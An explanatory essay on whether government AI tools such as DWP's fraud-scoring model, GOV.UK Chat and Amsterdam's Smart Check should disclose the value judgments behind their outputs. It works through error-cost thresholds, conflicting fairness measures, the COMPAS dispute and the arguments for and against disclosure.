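# Should Government AI Systems Disclaim Neutrality on Contested Decisions?

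## What it means for a government AI system to claim or disclaim neutrality

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort applications, prepare advice for officials and answer the public's questions. Many of the outputs bear on contested decisions, which are decisions that informed people disagree about because they weigh values differently, and not only because they lack facts. For instance, a benefits office that screens claims for fraud has to decide how many honest claimants it is willing to delay to stop one dishonest one. Statistics can inform that decision, but it remains a value judgment, a choice about what matters and how much. Once somebody has built that judgment into a system, it applies to every case the system handles.

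A neutrality claim is any statement or manner of presentation that implies an output favours no side. A chatbot may explicitly introduce itself as impartial, but a number shown to an official without explanation can also imply neutrality. A system disclaims neutrality when it discloses that its output rests on a value judgment that someone else could reasonably have made differently. Whether a government system should do so depends a good deal on its purpose and on which sense of "neutral" is meant.

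### Three kinds of system

Some tools score cases. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs one on requests for advances of Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit. An advance helps new claimants pay their bills before their first regular payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's public record of the tool, the model learned from the outcomes of past requests and gives the probability that a new one is fraudulent. An employee reviews the evidence for high-risk requests and approves or declines the payment. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, so small changes in a tool's threshold, the score above which it recommends action, can affect many people. In November 2026, DWP was testing another model to pick Universal Credit claims for review, with staff again making the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP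 Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

Other systems assist officials by drafting, summarising or advising. Consult, a British government tool, identifies themes in the free-text replies that people send to public consultations. DSIT's *Consult*, a record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes the output as an initial stage of analysis, which officials can cite in the consultation report alongside their own work. Departments can join a waitlist before a full rollout planned for 2027, according to a government notice, *Consult* (2026). Grouping replies takes judgment, even though it looks clerical, because two careful analysts can file the same reply under different headings. A minister who reads that "cost" was the leading theme is therefore reading an interpretation of what people meant.

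Chatbots answer the public directly. The Government Digital Service (GDS) launched GOV.UK Chat inside the GOV.UK app in May 2026, and GDS (2026) called it the biggest change in how people interact with government content since the website opened in 2012. A user can write that she has just had a baby and ask how the government can help. The chatbot answers from official guidance and links to its sources.

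Assistants and chatbots of this sort run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Training, the system prompt and retrieval shape what such a model writes. Training usually happens outside government. Anthropic trained the model behind GOV.UK Chat, and GDS does no training of its own. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model and that users normally do not see. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes instructing the model to base its answers only on GOV.UK guidance. In retrieval, software searches the guidance for passages close in meaning to the question, re-ranks them using weights that GDS staff chose for each type of document, and gives the best matches to the model. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat* reports that the index held about 100,000 pages, cut into roughly 700,000 passages,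 at the time of the October 2025 pilot. A separate check screens the draft answer before the user receives it.

Any of these stages can bias an answer. The GOV.UK Chat instructions ask the model to disregard its training data, but its command of language and habits of emphasis come from that training. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an outside company trains the model, an agency struggles to tell whether a discriminatory result comes from the data, the model's design or the prompts. Following the retrieved pages strictly does not make an answer neutral either, because the chatbot is then giving the government's account. Most users want that account when they ask how to apply for something, but they may not want it when they ask whether a policy is fair.

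### Four meanings of neutrality

People who call a system neutral may mean that it has no partisan aim. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They quote the philosopher John Rawls, who held that the state stays neutral if it does nothing *intended* to promote one comprehensive view of life over another. They distinguish this neutrality of aim from neutrality of consequences, and argue that neither can be proved, because outsiders cannot fully know a decision-maker's intent and nobody can fully predict effects. They also argue that complete neutrality is impossible, because even inaction favours the stronger side, though a system can be more or less neutral. The argument about inaction has most force against neutrality of effect, since a department can honestly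 have no partisan aim but hardly any policy leaves every group equally well off.

A second meaning is treating like cases alike, so that two applicants who match in every relevant respect get the same result. This depends on the rule and how faithfully the system applies it, and a consistent rule can still affect some groups more than others. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that declines benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months. The rule doesn't mention sex, but it may deny benefits to women on maternity leave.

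The fourth meaning of neutrality comes from the civil service. Under Britain's Civil Service Code, officials should serve governments of different political persuasions equally well. An impartial official may draft the best case for a minister's policy, provided she would do the same for the next minister. Officials owe this duty to the elected government of the day, so an AI system that meets it may look one-sided to a citizen who voted for the opposition.

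The Universal Credit model shows that a system can be neutral in one sense and not in another. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), examined a year of the model's results. Requests from non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as those from UK nationals to be referred to an employee as high risk. Once referred, they were about equally likely to be refused, with a ratio of 0.97, a difference that chance could explain. Nationality is apparently not an input. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), by the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, reports that DWP assured the IMA that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor.

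If that is right, two requests with identical inputs get the same score regardless of the claimant's passport, and the model treats like cases alike. But it affects the two groups unequally, because legitimate claimants from abroad face the extra check more often. The median delay for a claimant whom the employee then approves is one day. The model also serves the elected government, since DWP cites a manifesto commitment to reduce waste among its reasons for tackling fraud. "The model is neutral" is therefore true in some senses and false in another, and a reader cannot tell from that sentence alone which sense its author meant.

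These figures should be read with some caution because a referral counts as "correct" when an employee refuses the payment, so any bias in employees' decisions affects the measure, and because the IMA relied on classified material that outsiders cannot check. DWP interpreted the nationality result as a mismatch that warranted retraining the model, but judged the overall concern about discrimination to be minimal. The results were plainly worse for some age groups. Requests from people aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as those from people aged 35 to 44, and the referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct, which is hard to defend under any of the statistical readings.

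### Disputes over facts and disputes over values

The same programme also illustrates two sorts of disagreement. DWP estimates that fraud and error in advances cost between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25. The range is wide because the true figure is unknown, and better measurement would narrow it. But measurement cannot settle how much delay to honest claimants is worth accepting to recover a given sum, so two people could agree on every figure in the fairness assessment and still set different thresholds.

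In practice, facts and values are mixed together. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user who asks what share of the budget should go to schools, which is a question about values. If a system replies with the current share, say 30 per cent, it states a fact, but the user may well take it as an endorsement of that figure. An accurate answer can therefore still seem to take a side.

The opposite confusion, treating a settled fact as a question of values because it is politically disputed, is at least as likely. Joe Biden won the 2020 US presidential election. State officials certified the result and the courts rejected the challenges to it, yet many Republican voters have continued to tell pollsters that they do not accept it. The disagreement follows party lines, but it does not come from weighing values differently. A system that told users that reasonable people differ on who won would be misinforming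 them. The intensity of a political dispute is therefore a poor guide to whether a disclaimer belongs. A more useful test is whether the two sides would still disagree if they accepted the same evidence.

### Five things an agency can do

When an output rests on a value judgment, the agency has five options. The table shows how each would apply when an employee opens a high-risk request for an advance. The first row describes DWP's actual practice, and the wording in the other rows is invented.

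| Course | What the employee reads |
|---|---|
| Say nothing | The request, with no score and no mention of a model |
| Claim neutrality | "Objective risk assessment: high." |
| General disclaimer | "Risk scores can be wrong or biased. Use your own judgment." |
| Value flag | "This request scored above the threshold. The department set the threshold low, accepting more delay for honest claimants in order to stop more fraud. Under a higher one, this request would have gone straight to payment." |
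| Refuse | "No score available. Please assess this request unaided." |

Withholding information about a model is not always evasive. To guard against human bias, DWP does not tell its employees a case's score or where the referral came from, and it mixes in requests from a control group. Employees who do not know that a model picked a case cannot give its advice more weight than it deserves, an error known as automation bias. The department does publish facts about the model elsewhere, though it withholds the architecture and most details of the data under an exemption in freedom of information law.

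A general disclaimer is a standing notice that a system may be wrong or biased, with no information about any particular output. The guidance page *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) warns that "AI tools can sometimes make mistakes" and advises users to double-check answers against the linked pages. New users of the app see a similar reminder on one of three opening screens, according to GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). Both notices concern accuracy. A user who follows the links can check whether the answer matches the guidance, but not what choices went into the guidance.

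A value flag is attached to a particular output and states which value judgment the output rests on, who made that judgment, and what would change under a different one. Fisher and colleagues group general disclaimers and explicit acknowledgements of bias together as "output transparency", but whoever writes the notice can put a disclaimer on every screen on the first day and can't write a flag until someone has identified the judgment. For a scoring tool, the people who set the threshold can identify it. This is harder for a language model because there may be no one who chose the emphasis of a given answer, and Fisher and colleagues warn that asking a model to analyse its own bias could amplify that bias.

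A system can refuse to address a question. Users easily recognise a refusal, and it avoids giving a contentious answer. Refusals also frustrate people with ordinary questions, and Fisher and colleagues note that they could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. If a model refuses questions from one political direction more often than from the other, the refusals create a slant, a measurable tendency to favour one side. GDS tries to reduce the effect by giving partial answers where the guidance doesn't fully cover a question.

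Fisher and colleagues also recommend setting out every reasonable view in some cases. This is a way of writing the answer rather than a sixth course, because an agency can do it with or without a notice. Deciding which views count as reasonable is also a value judgment.

### Who reads the output

The best available inventory suggests that only a small minority of government AI systems are tools for the public, such as the chatbots that public debate tends to picture. On 28 November 2025 Canada published a register of more than 400 AI systems at 42 federal institutions (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that departments had intended 86.3 per cent of the systems, roughly 350, for government employees. All three kinds of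 system appear in the register. The border agency scores the risk of low-value courier parcels, several departments have adopted or adapted a staff chatbot called CANChat, and the public can ask AgPal Chat about more than 400 government programmes.

The data are rough, and Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, describes them as a conversation starter compiled from different sources. Only 39 per cent of the listed systems were in production. The register leaves out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers, and Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a tool the immigration department uses in processing visa applications. Both omissions probably make the share of staff tools look smaller than it is. But the figure counts systems, not people, and one busy chatbot may reach more citizens than a hundred internal tools. A second version of the register is due by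 the end of 2026, and in June the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* listed the draft as on schedule.

The usual reader of a government system's output is an official. An importer whose parcel scores badly may face an inspection without seeing the score, and a benefit claimant receives a payment or a refusal. Any notice attached to the output therefore reaches only the official unless the agency passes it on.

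## How to find the value judgments inside a recommendation

The official who reads a risk score or a summary rarely made the choices behind it. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out that organisations often deploy systems after other people have made many of the important choices. Somebody has to find those choices before an agency can decide what to disclose. Public registers don't help much. Das and colleagues found that Canada's register gives technical descriptions but mostly leaves out the human discretion and uncertainty in running a system. A reviewer therefore needs to read the design documents and talk to the people who wrote them.

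Zuiderveen Borgesius draws on a list by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst of ways a system can discriminate without anyone intending it. Their list covers the outcome the system predicts, the labels on past cases, the sample, the input variables, and inputs that stand in for a characteristic such as ethnicity. Value judgments enter at the same points and at several later ones.

| Where to look | What to ask |
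|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | What does a high score predict, and what else could the agency have predicted? |
| Data taken as truth | Who decided which past cases counted as fraud or error? |
| Cost of each error | How bad is a wrongful investigation compared with a missed overpayment? |
| Threshold | Who set it, and what costs does it imply? |
| Definition of fairness | Which groups did the team compare, and on what measure? |
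| Options left out | What could the official do that the system never recommends? |
| Sources and wording, for text | What did the model receive, and how did it count, group and describe it? |

At each point, the reviewer can swap in a choice that an informed critic would defend and see whether the recommendations change. A choice that barely changes them doesn't need a notice. Otherwise, she asks whether better evidence would show which choice was right. If it wouldn't, the choice is a value judgment, and she should record the facts needed for a value flag.

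### The outcome and the data

A model has to predict something measurable, which is rarely exactly what the agency cares about. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that wants software to pick out good employees. The company could define a good employee as one who sells a lot or as one who is never late. If poorer staff live further away and get stuck in traffic, the second definition counts against them however well they work. In a benefits office, "overpayment" can cover deliberate fraud, a claimant's honest mistake and the office's own error. A model that predicts all three together will send confused claimants to the same investigators as dishonest ones.

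Models are often trained on past decisions as if those decisions were correct. In the 1980s a British medical school used earlier admission files to build a program that sorted applicants. The program discriminated against women and people from immigrant families because the staff who had handled those files had. A biased sample has a similar effect. If police stop immigrants more often, they will record more of the crimes that immigrants commit, and a model trained on those records will overestimate immigrants' share of crime.

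### The cost of each error and the threshold

Suppose a model gives each benefit claim a probability *p* of containing an overpayment. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrongful investigation, or false positive, and C_FN the cost of a missed overpayment, or false negative. If the office investigates, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that it troubles someone for nothing, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it leaves the claim alone, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Investigating is the cheaper course when

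(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

and solving for *p* gives the threshold above which the office should investigate:

*p\** = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the general form of this rule and noted that the costs can include wasted time or the severity of an illness, as well as money. Only the ratio of the costs affects the threshold. If a missed overpayment is four times as bad as a wrongful investigation, *p\** is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2.

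In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 claims, 600 have a 5 per cent chance of containing an overpayment, 250 have a 30 per cent chance, 100 have a 60 per cent chance and 50 have a 90 per cent chance. If those probabilities are accurate, about 210 of the claims contain an overpayment.

| Value judgment | *p\** | Investigated | Wrongly investigated | Overpayments missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss is four times as bad | 0.2 | 400 | 220 | 30 |
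| The errors are equally bad | 0.5 | 150 | 45 | 105 |
| A wrongful investigation is four times as bad | 0.8 | 50 | 5 | 165 |

The claims and the model are the same in every row, so whether 350 people face an investigation depends entirely on how the office weighs one error against the other. Under the first policy, an official might see "high risk" on a claim with a 30 per cent chance of overpayment, although seven in ten such claimants have received the right amount.

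Even a team that never discussed how to weigh the two errors has chosen a ratio between them. Elkan points out that standard learning methods, which aim for the greatest accuracy, implicitly use a threshold of 0.5 and so treat the two errors as equally bad. A reviewer can calculate the ratio of C_FN to C_FP implied by any threshold *p\** as (1 − *p\**)/*p\**. A threshold of 0.1 means the agency is acting as if one missed overpayment were as bad as nine wrongful investigations. Officials may find that ratio easier to debate than the threshold itself.

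Evidence can narrow the argument, since an economist can estimate what an overpayment costs the treasury or how long an investigation delays a payment. But *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates from criminal justice that treat missing a reoffender as anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Under the rule above, those figures give thresholds from about 28 per cent down to 6 per cent. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) describes the same trade-off in medicine, where a doctor must weigh unnecessary chemotherapy against an untreated cancer that may kill the patient, and concludes that the choice requires a judgment about how bad each error is relative to the other. An analyst can estimate the probabilities and ask a minister how to weigh the two errors, though philosophers dispute whether advisers can leave value judgments entirely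 to others.

The simple rule also assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives a fuller version that includes the benefits of correct decisions. An investigation takes staff time even when it finds an overpayment, so the office should subtract the cost of that time from the cost of a miss. These costs are easy to get wrong. Elkan shows that the costs supplied with a well-known set of German loan data contradict each other. They include a charge for turning away a good customer but none for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases.

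### Why measures of fairness conflict

Once the agency has a threshold, it still has to decide how the errors may fall on different groups. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people *without* an overpayment whom the tool flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with one whom it misses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who really have one. All three sound like things that a fair tool should equalise between groups. Chouldechova showed that they are tied together by an identity in which *p* now stands for the base rate, the share of the whole group with an overpayment:

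FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from simple counting. For example, a tool might have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 claimants, where 20 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second have an overpayment. In the first group, the tool catches 140 of the 200 people with an overpayment. They make up 60 per cent of everyone it flags, so it also wrongly flags about 93 of the 800 people without one, or about 12 per cent. In the second group, it catches 280 of the 400 people with an overpayment and wrongly flags about 187 of the 600 without one, or about 31 per cent. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but someone without an overpayment is more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged in the second.

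The agency could force the false positive rates to match by holding the second group's rate at 12 per cent. If flags stayed equally reliable, the identity implies that the tool would miss 74 per cent of that group's overpayments (its false negative rate), compared with 30 per cent of the first group's. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes. Other definitions of fairness conflict in similar ways. Statistical parity requires the tool to flag the same share of each group, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that a tool can combine it with equal error rates only if the base rates match or the tool classifies at random.

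### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute of this kind is over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and in the 2016 Loomis case Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult it at sentencing, with written warnings. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 Broward defendants with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 44.9 per cent of black defendants had scored 5 or higher, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, COMPAS had rated 47.7 per cent of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28.0 per cent of black defendants.

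Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score meant much the same for both groups. ProPublica's own tables support this, since 63 per cent of black defendants with higher scores were rearrested, as were 59 per cent of white defendants with such scores. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right, because they were measuring different things. The base rates of rearrest were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If the PPV and FNR for white defendants had been the same as for black defendants, the identity would give a white false positive rate of 27 per cent. That is still far below the 45 per cent for black defendants, so most of the gap follows from the base rates.

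The philosopher Robert Long thinks this settles the matter in favour of Northpointe's kind of measure, though he does not defend the use of COMPAS. In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), he argues that a procedure is fair when it properly weighs the interests of everyone it might wrongly harm, and that it does this through its threshold. To equalise false positive rates, a court would have to detain some white defendants while releasing black defendants who were just as likely to be rearrested. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) likewise found that the prevailing definitions of fairness require different thresholds for different races. Long adds that if the county gave money to high-risk defendants, equal false positive rates would require black defendants to have higher scores than white defendants to get it.

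Chouldechova puts more weight on who bears the harm. When a high score brings a harsher penalty, a group with a higher false positive rate has more members who receive that penalty although they would not have reoffended, even if the court treats everyone with the same score alike. Long's argument is persuasive about thresholds, but it relies on the score measuring the right thing. As Long acknowledges, COMPAS can be checked only against rearrest. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, a score of 8 can mean the same chance of arrest in both groups but a different chance of crime. The dispute about fairness therefore depends on whether rearrest is an accurate measure of reoffending.

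COMPAS is not very accurate. ProPublica found that it predicted rearrest correctly 61 per cent of the time. For *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants. Their predictions were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. The *Official Response to Science Advances* from equivant (formerly Northpointe) objected that the researchers had no independent sample for validation and had credited the tool with 137 inputs when it uses only a few of these to predict. The objection about inputs is about the tool's complexity, not its accuracy, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) still puts the tool's maximum accuracy at around 65 per cent.

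*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a data-processing error in ProPublica's analysis that had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The error also distorted the predictive values, but it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica had based its charge. The disparity in false positives also does not depend on counting a score of 5 as high. It grew to about three to one when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above.

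### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to choose among these measures before it launched a tool. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted fewer, better-aimed investigations. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

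The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postal codes because they can stand in for ethnicity. The city admitted that the label "investigation worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. Journalists later obtained the model and its results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version:

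| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Foreigners fared worse under the model on the first three measures, and the Dutch fared worse on the last. A press officer could therefore have cited accurate figures to call the model biased against either group.

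The city chose the second measure, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. It rejected the last measure as too concerned with efficiency. That is a defensible value judgment, but equalising the second measure can still leave blameless people in one group more likely to be flagged. Judging from the figures, about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60 per cent of the others were worth investigating. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to match the Dutch share of 13.7 per cent, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have faced a 34 per cent chance of a flag, against 26 per cent for a blameless Dutch one.

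The team reweighted the training data to reduce the gap. It gave less weight to applicants of non-Western nationality whose files had merited investigation, and more weight to those whose files had not. This reduced the gap on the city's chosen measure. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of wrong flags grew substantially, and that the model became less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

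The city then tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants and women now receiving more of the wrongful flags. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the right ones. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

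The threshold was probably part of the trouble. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, but its scores were not true probabilities, because more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the actual population. Using Elkan's formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another, with rates of 50 and 7 per cent, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real probability of about 9 per cent. A threshold there treats a miss as roughly ten times as bad as a wrongful investigation, whereas a threshold at a true probability of 0.56 would treat the wrongful investigation as slightly worse. The calculation is rough, because a caseworker's flag does not prove an error, but it suggests how a team can adopt a severe value judgment without anyone having argued for it. Lighthouse Reports also concluded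 that the threshold had been too low.

The city mentioned none of this in its public description of the tool, an entry titled *Researchworthiness* in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms. There, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, but did not name the measure it used. The city last edited the entry in September 2025, nearly two years after the pilot ended. The entry now marks the tool as out of use but still includes the claim.

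### The options left out

A reviewer who looks only at the model can miss the choice of what to build. Smart Check could only recommend for or against an investigation, not a phone call to ask for a missing document, although many problems in applications are paperwork errors. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. Such a tool could use much the same data but would reflect a different view of what goes wrong in a welfare system.

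Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age. It then objected to the whole project, and in March 2022 called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and told its elected councillors about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. The Pulitzer Center quotes one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, who said questions such as what counts as bias belong to politics or ethics and are "something you cannot put into a checkbox."

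Doing without the tool was not neutral either, because the city returned to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, complained that people treated going back to caseworkers as no decision at all. An honest inventory includes the existing process as an option, with its error rates if the agency has them.

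### A summary of a public consultation

Text may have no threshold to find, but the same questions apply. Governments have good reason to want help with consultations. One recent American air-quality standard required officials to process 700,000 comments, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). Caputo argues that agencies could use AI to handle such volumes, and that courts and the public could use it to uncover the assumptions behind the resulting decisions.

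Suppose a transport department proposes to cut the speed limit in towns from 30 to 20 miles an hour and asks a language model to summarise 10,000 replies. Of these, 6,000 are copies of one campaign letter against the plan. People wrote the other 4,000 themselves, 2,600 of them in favour and 1,400 against. If the model counts every reply, 74 per cent of respondents oppose the plan. If it counts the campaign letter once, 65 per cent of the distinct replies support it. Both figures are correct, but choosing between them means deciding whether people who sent a copied letter should count as much as people who wrote their own, and more evidence can't settle that.

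Grouping the replies involves a similar choice. Suppose 1,200 of the individual replies mention children's safety, 700 mention slower journeys, 450 late buses and 350 delivery costs, with no overlap between the last three. Children's safety is the leading theme if the model lists all four separately, but if it merges the other three under "delay and cost", that theme leads with 1,500. The grouping therefore changes what a minister who reads only the first line of the summary will think the public cares about.

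The instructions may also ask for the five most common themes. This ranks concerns by how many people raised them rather than by how much harm they describe, so it leaves out a dozen ambulance crews who warn that speed humps would slow them down. Wording also matters, since "residents fear longer journeys" makes the objection sound like a feeling, while "residents pointed out that journeys would take longer" accepts it as true.

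Not every choice in the summary is a value judgment. If 300 people object that the limit would apply to motorways, and the proposal plainly excludes motorways, the summary should report the objection and correct the error.

A reviewer can find the remaining judgments by first running the same instructions several times to see how much the summary varies by chance. She can then change one instruction at a time, for example by asking the model to count campaign letters once or to rank themes by seriousness, and note which differences in the summary exceed that variation. Two analysts who sort a sample of replies by hand, without seeing each other's headings, will expose other choices. Some of these can be traced to a person, such as the official who wrote the instruction to list five themes, but others, like merging late buses with delivery costs, may not be traceable to anyone. An official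 who signs the summary has to decide whether to keep them.

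## Whether the system should disclose them: the arguments on each side

Once a reviewer has found the value judgments in a system, the agency must decide whether to disclose them. There are three arguments for disclosure, each concerning a different audience: the person who reads the output, the public, and the officials who are accountable for the result.

### The case for disclosure

The argument from honesty is that an agency should not mislead people about the grounds for its advice. If a benefits office's system labels a claim "high risk" without comment, staff will probably assume that the evidence alone determined the label, when it also depends on how the department weighed delays for honest claimants against missed fraud. The agency should therefore tell them about the weighting. Caputo uses the term "values laundering" for hiding contestable choices behind apparently neutral technology,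 and adds that officials may find it convenient because they can blame a machine for harm that a policy caused.

The strength of this argument depends on what the reader already knows. Drivers know that a 30-mile-an-hour speed limit is a policy choice, and when everyone knows this about a figure, leaving out a notice misleads nobody. The argument is therefore strongest against using words like "objective" and weaker as a reason to put a notice on every output.

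The second argument is based on the right to object. Political philosophers in the tradition of John Rawls hold that a state may impose rules on people only for reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or outlook. This requirement, called public reason, doesn't give each citizen a veto. People who share a landlord's religion, for instance, could not complain that a fairer system had ended their advantage in getting a flat. But the state must give its reasons, and people can contest a weighting only if they know of it.

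The explanations agencies give individuals rarely mention weightings. In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) criticise the popular "counterfactual" kind, which tells someone what would have changed her result. A claimant might learn that her claim would have gone straight to payment if she had moved house less often. That may be useful to her, but it assumes that moving house is a fair ground for suspicion. Such an explanation can also conceal discrimination, because if a model uses postcodes as a stand-in for race, race will never appear among the reasons given.

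Loi and colleagues propose "design publicity" instead. The agency would publish the system's goals and moral limits, how the developers turned these into something measurable, how well the system performs against those measures, and proof that it applies the same rule to everyone. In their example, a stadium uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The supplier declares that it considers admitting one terrorist and turning away one innocent fan equally bad, and so trains the system for accuracy alone. By the rule for thresholds in the previous section, this means turning people away only if they are more likely than not to be terrorists. Because the supplier has disclosed this judgment, which an accuracy figure alone would not reveal, a security expert could object that admitting a terrorist is a thousand times worse. That weighting would lower the threshold to about 0.1 per cent and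 stop many more innocent fans.

Design publicity requires less of an agency than a value flag does. Loi and colleagues envisage a public that judges the system impartially and as a whole, so a published document could meet their standard even if individual decisions carried no notice. They also argue that when a justified rule is applied consistently, each decision under it is justified, including those based on a wrong prediction. This is hard on an honest claimant whose payment is delayed by such a prediction. She has little ground for complaint afterwards, which makes public debate about the rule more important. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) add in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* that transparency is meaningful only if it connects to people's lives and lets them act. A register entry that claimants cannot understand or use in an appeal would not meet that standard.

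The third argument is that administrative law expects officials to give reasons that a court can review, and they cannot defend a weighting they have never seen. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on earlier legal research to describe how machine learning in agencies can bypass reason-giving and review, and how agencies can bypass public participation by updating a model to change a rule instead of consulting the public. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm disproportionately flagged families with a migration background. When parents challenged the results, officials said they could not access the algorithm's inputs, and some reportedly gave its output as their only justification.

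This does not mean that every official must see every weighting. DWP deliberately hides scores from the employees who review requests for advances. An employee who judges the evidence afresh can answer for her own decision, but she cannot explain why one claimant was reviewed and another was not, so someone else in the department has to. Caputo similarly distinguishes understanding the reasons for a decision from being able to identify who is responsible for it.

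### Objections and replies

A government system can disclose a weighting without apologising for it. The notice could read, "The department set this threshold under the minister's fraud policy," which presents the choice as one made with democratic authority. A minister might object that a weighting chosen by elected people is policy, and that calling it bias insults the voters. She would be right about the word, but her objection applies to an apologetic notice and not to one like this.

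The objection also assumes that somebody with authority made the choice. Legislatures seldom debate thresholds, and Caputo notes that the US Congress often gives agencies little specific guidance on how to make trade-offs. Amsterdam's Smart Check seems to have had a severe threshold that nobody had argued for. If the city had been required to say who chose that threshold, it would have had to notice that perhaps nobody did.

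Another worry is that public servants should keep their opinions to themselves. An official who told claimants that she found the fraud policy harsh would breach her duty of impartiality, and software should not express such opinions either. But saying that a policy rests on a choice is different from saying that the choice was wrong, and officials routinely set out options and their drawbacks for ministers without taking sides. An accurate flag can still seem to take sides if it mentions only the drawback ("The department accepts more delay for honest claimants") or only the aim ("The department set the threshold to stop more fraud"). A flag that gives both is less likely to be mistaken for criticism or promotion.

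Flags can also make settled facts look disputed. A parent who sees a notice about value judgments beside an answer on vaccine safety may conclude that doctors disagree. Fisher and colleagues warn of "both-sidesism", in which weak views appear as credible as strong ones. They also point out that the quality of information can differ between political camps, so balance may mean including worse information.

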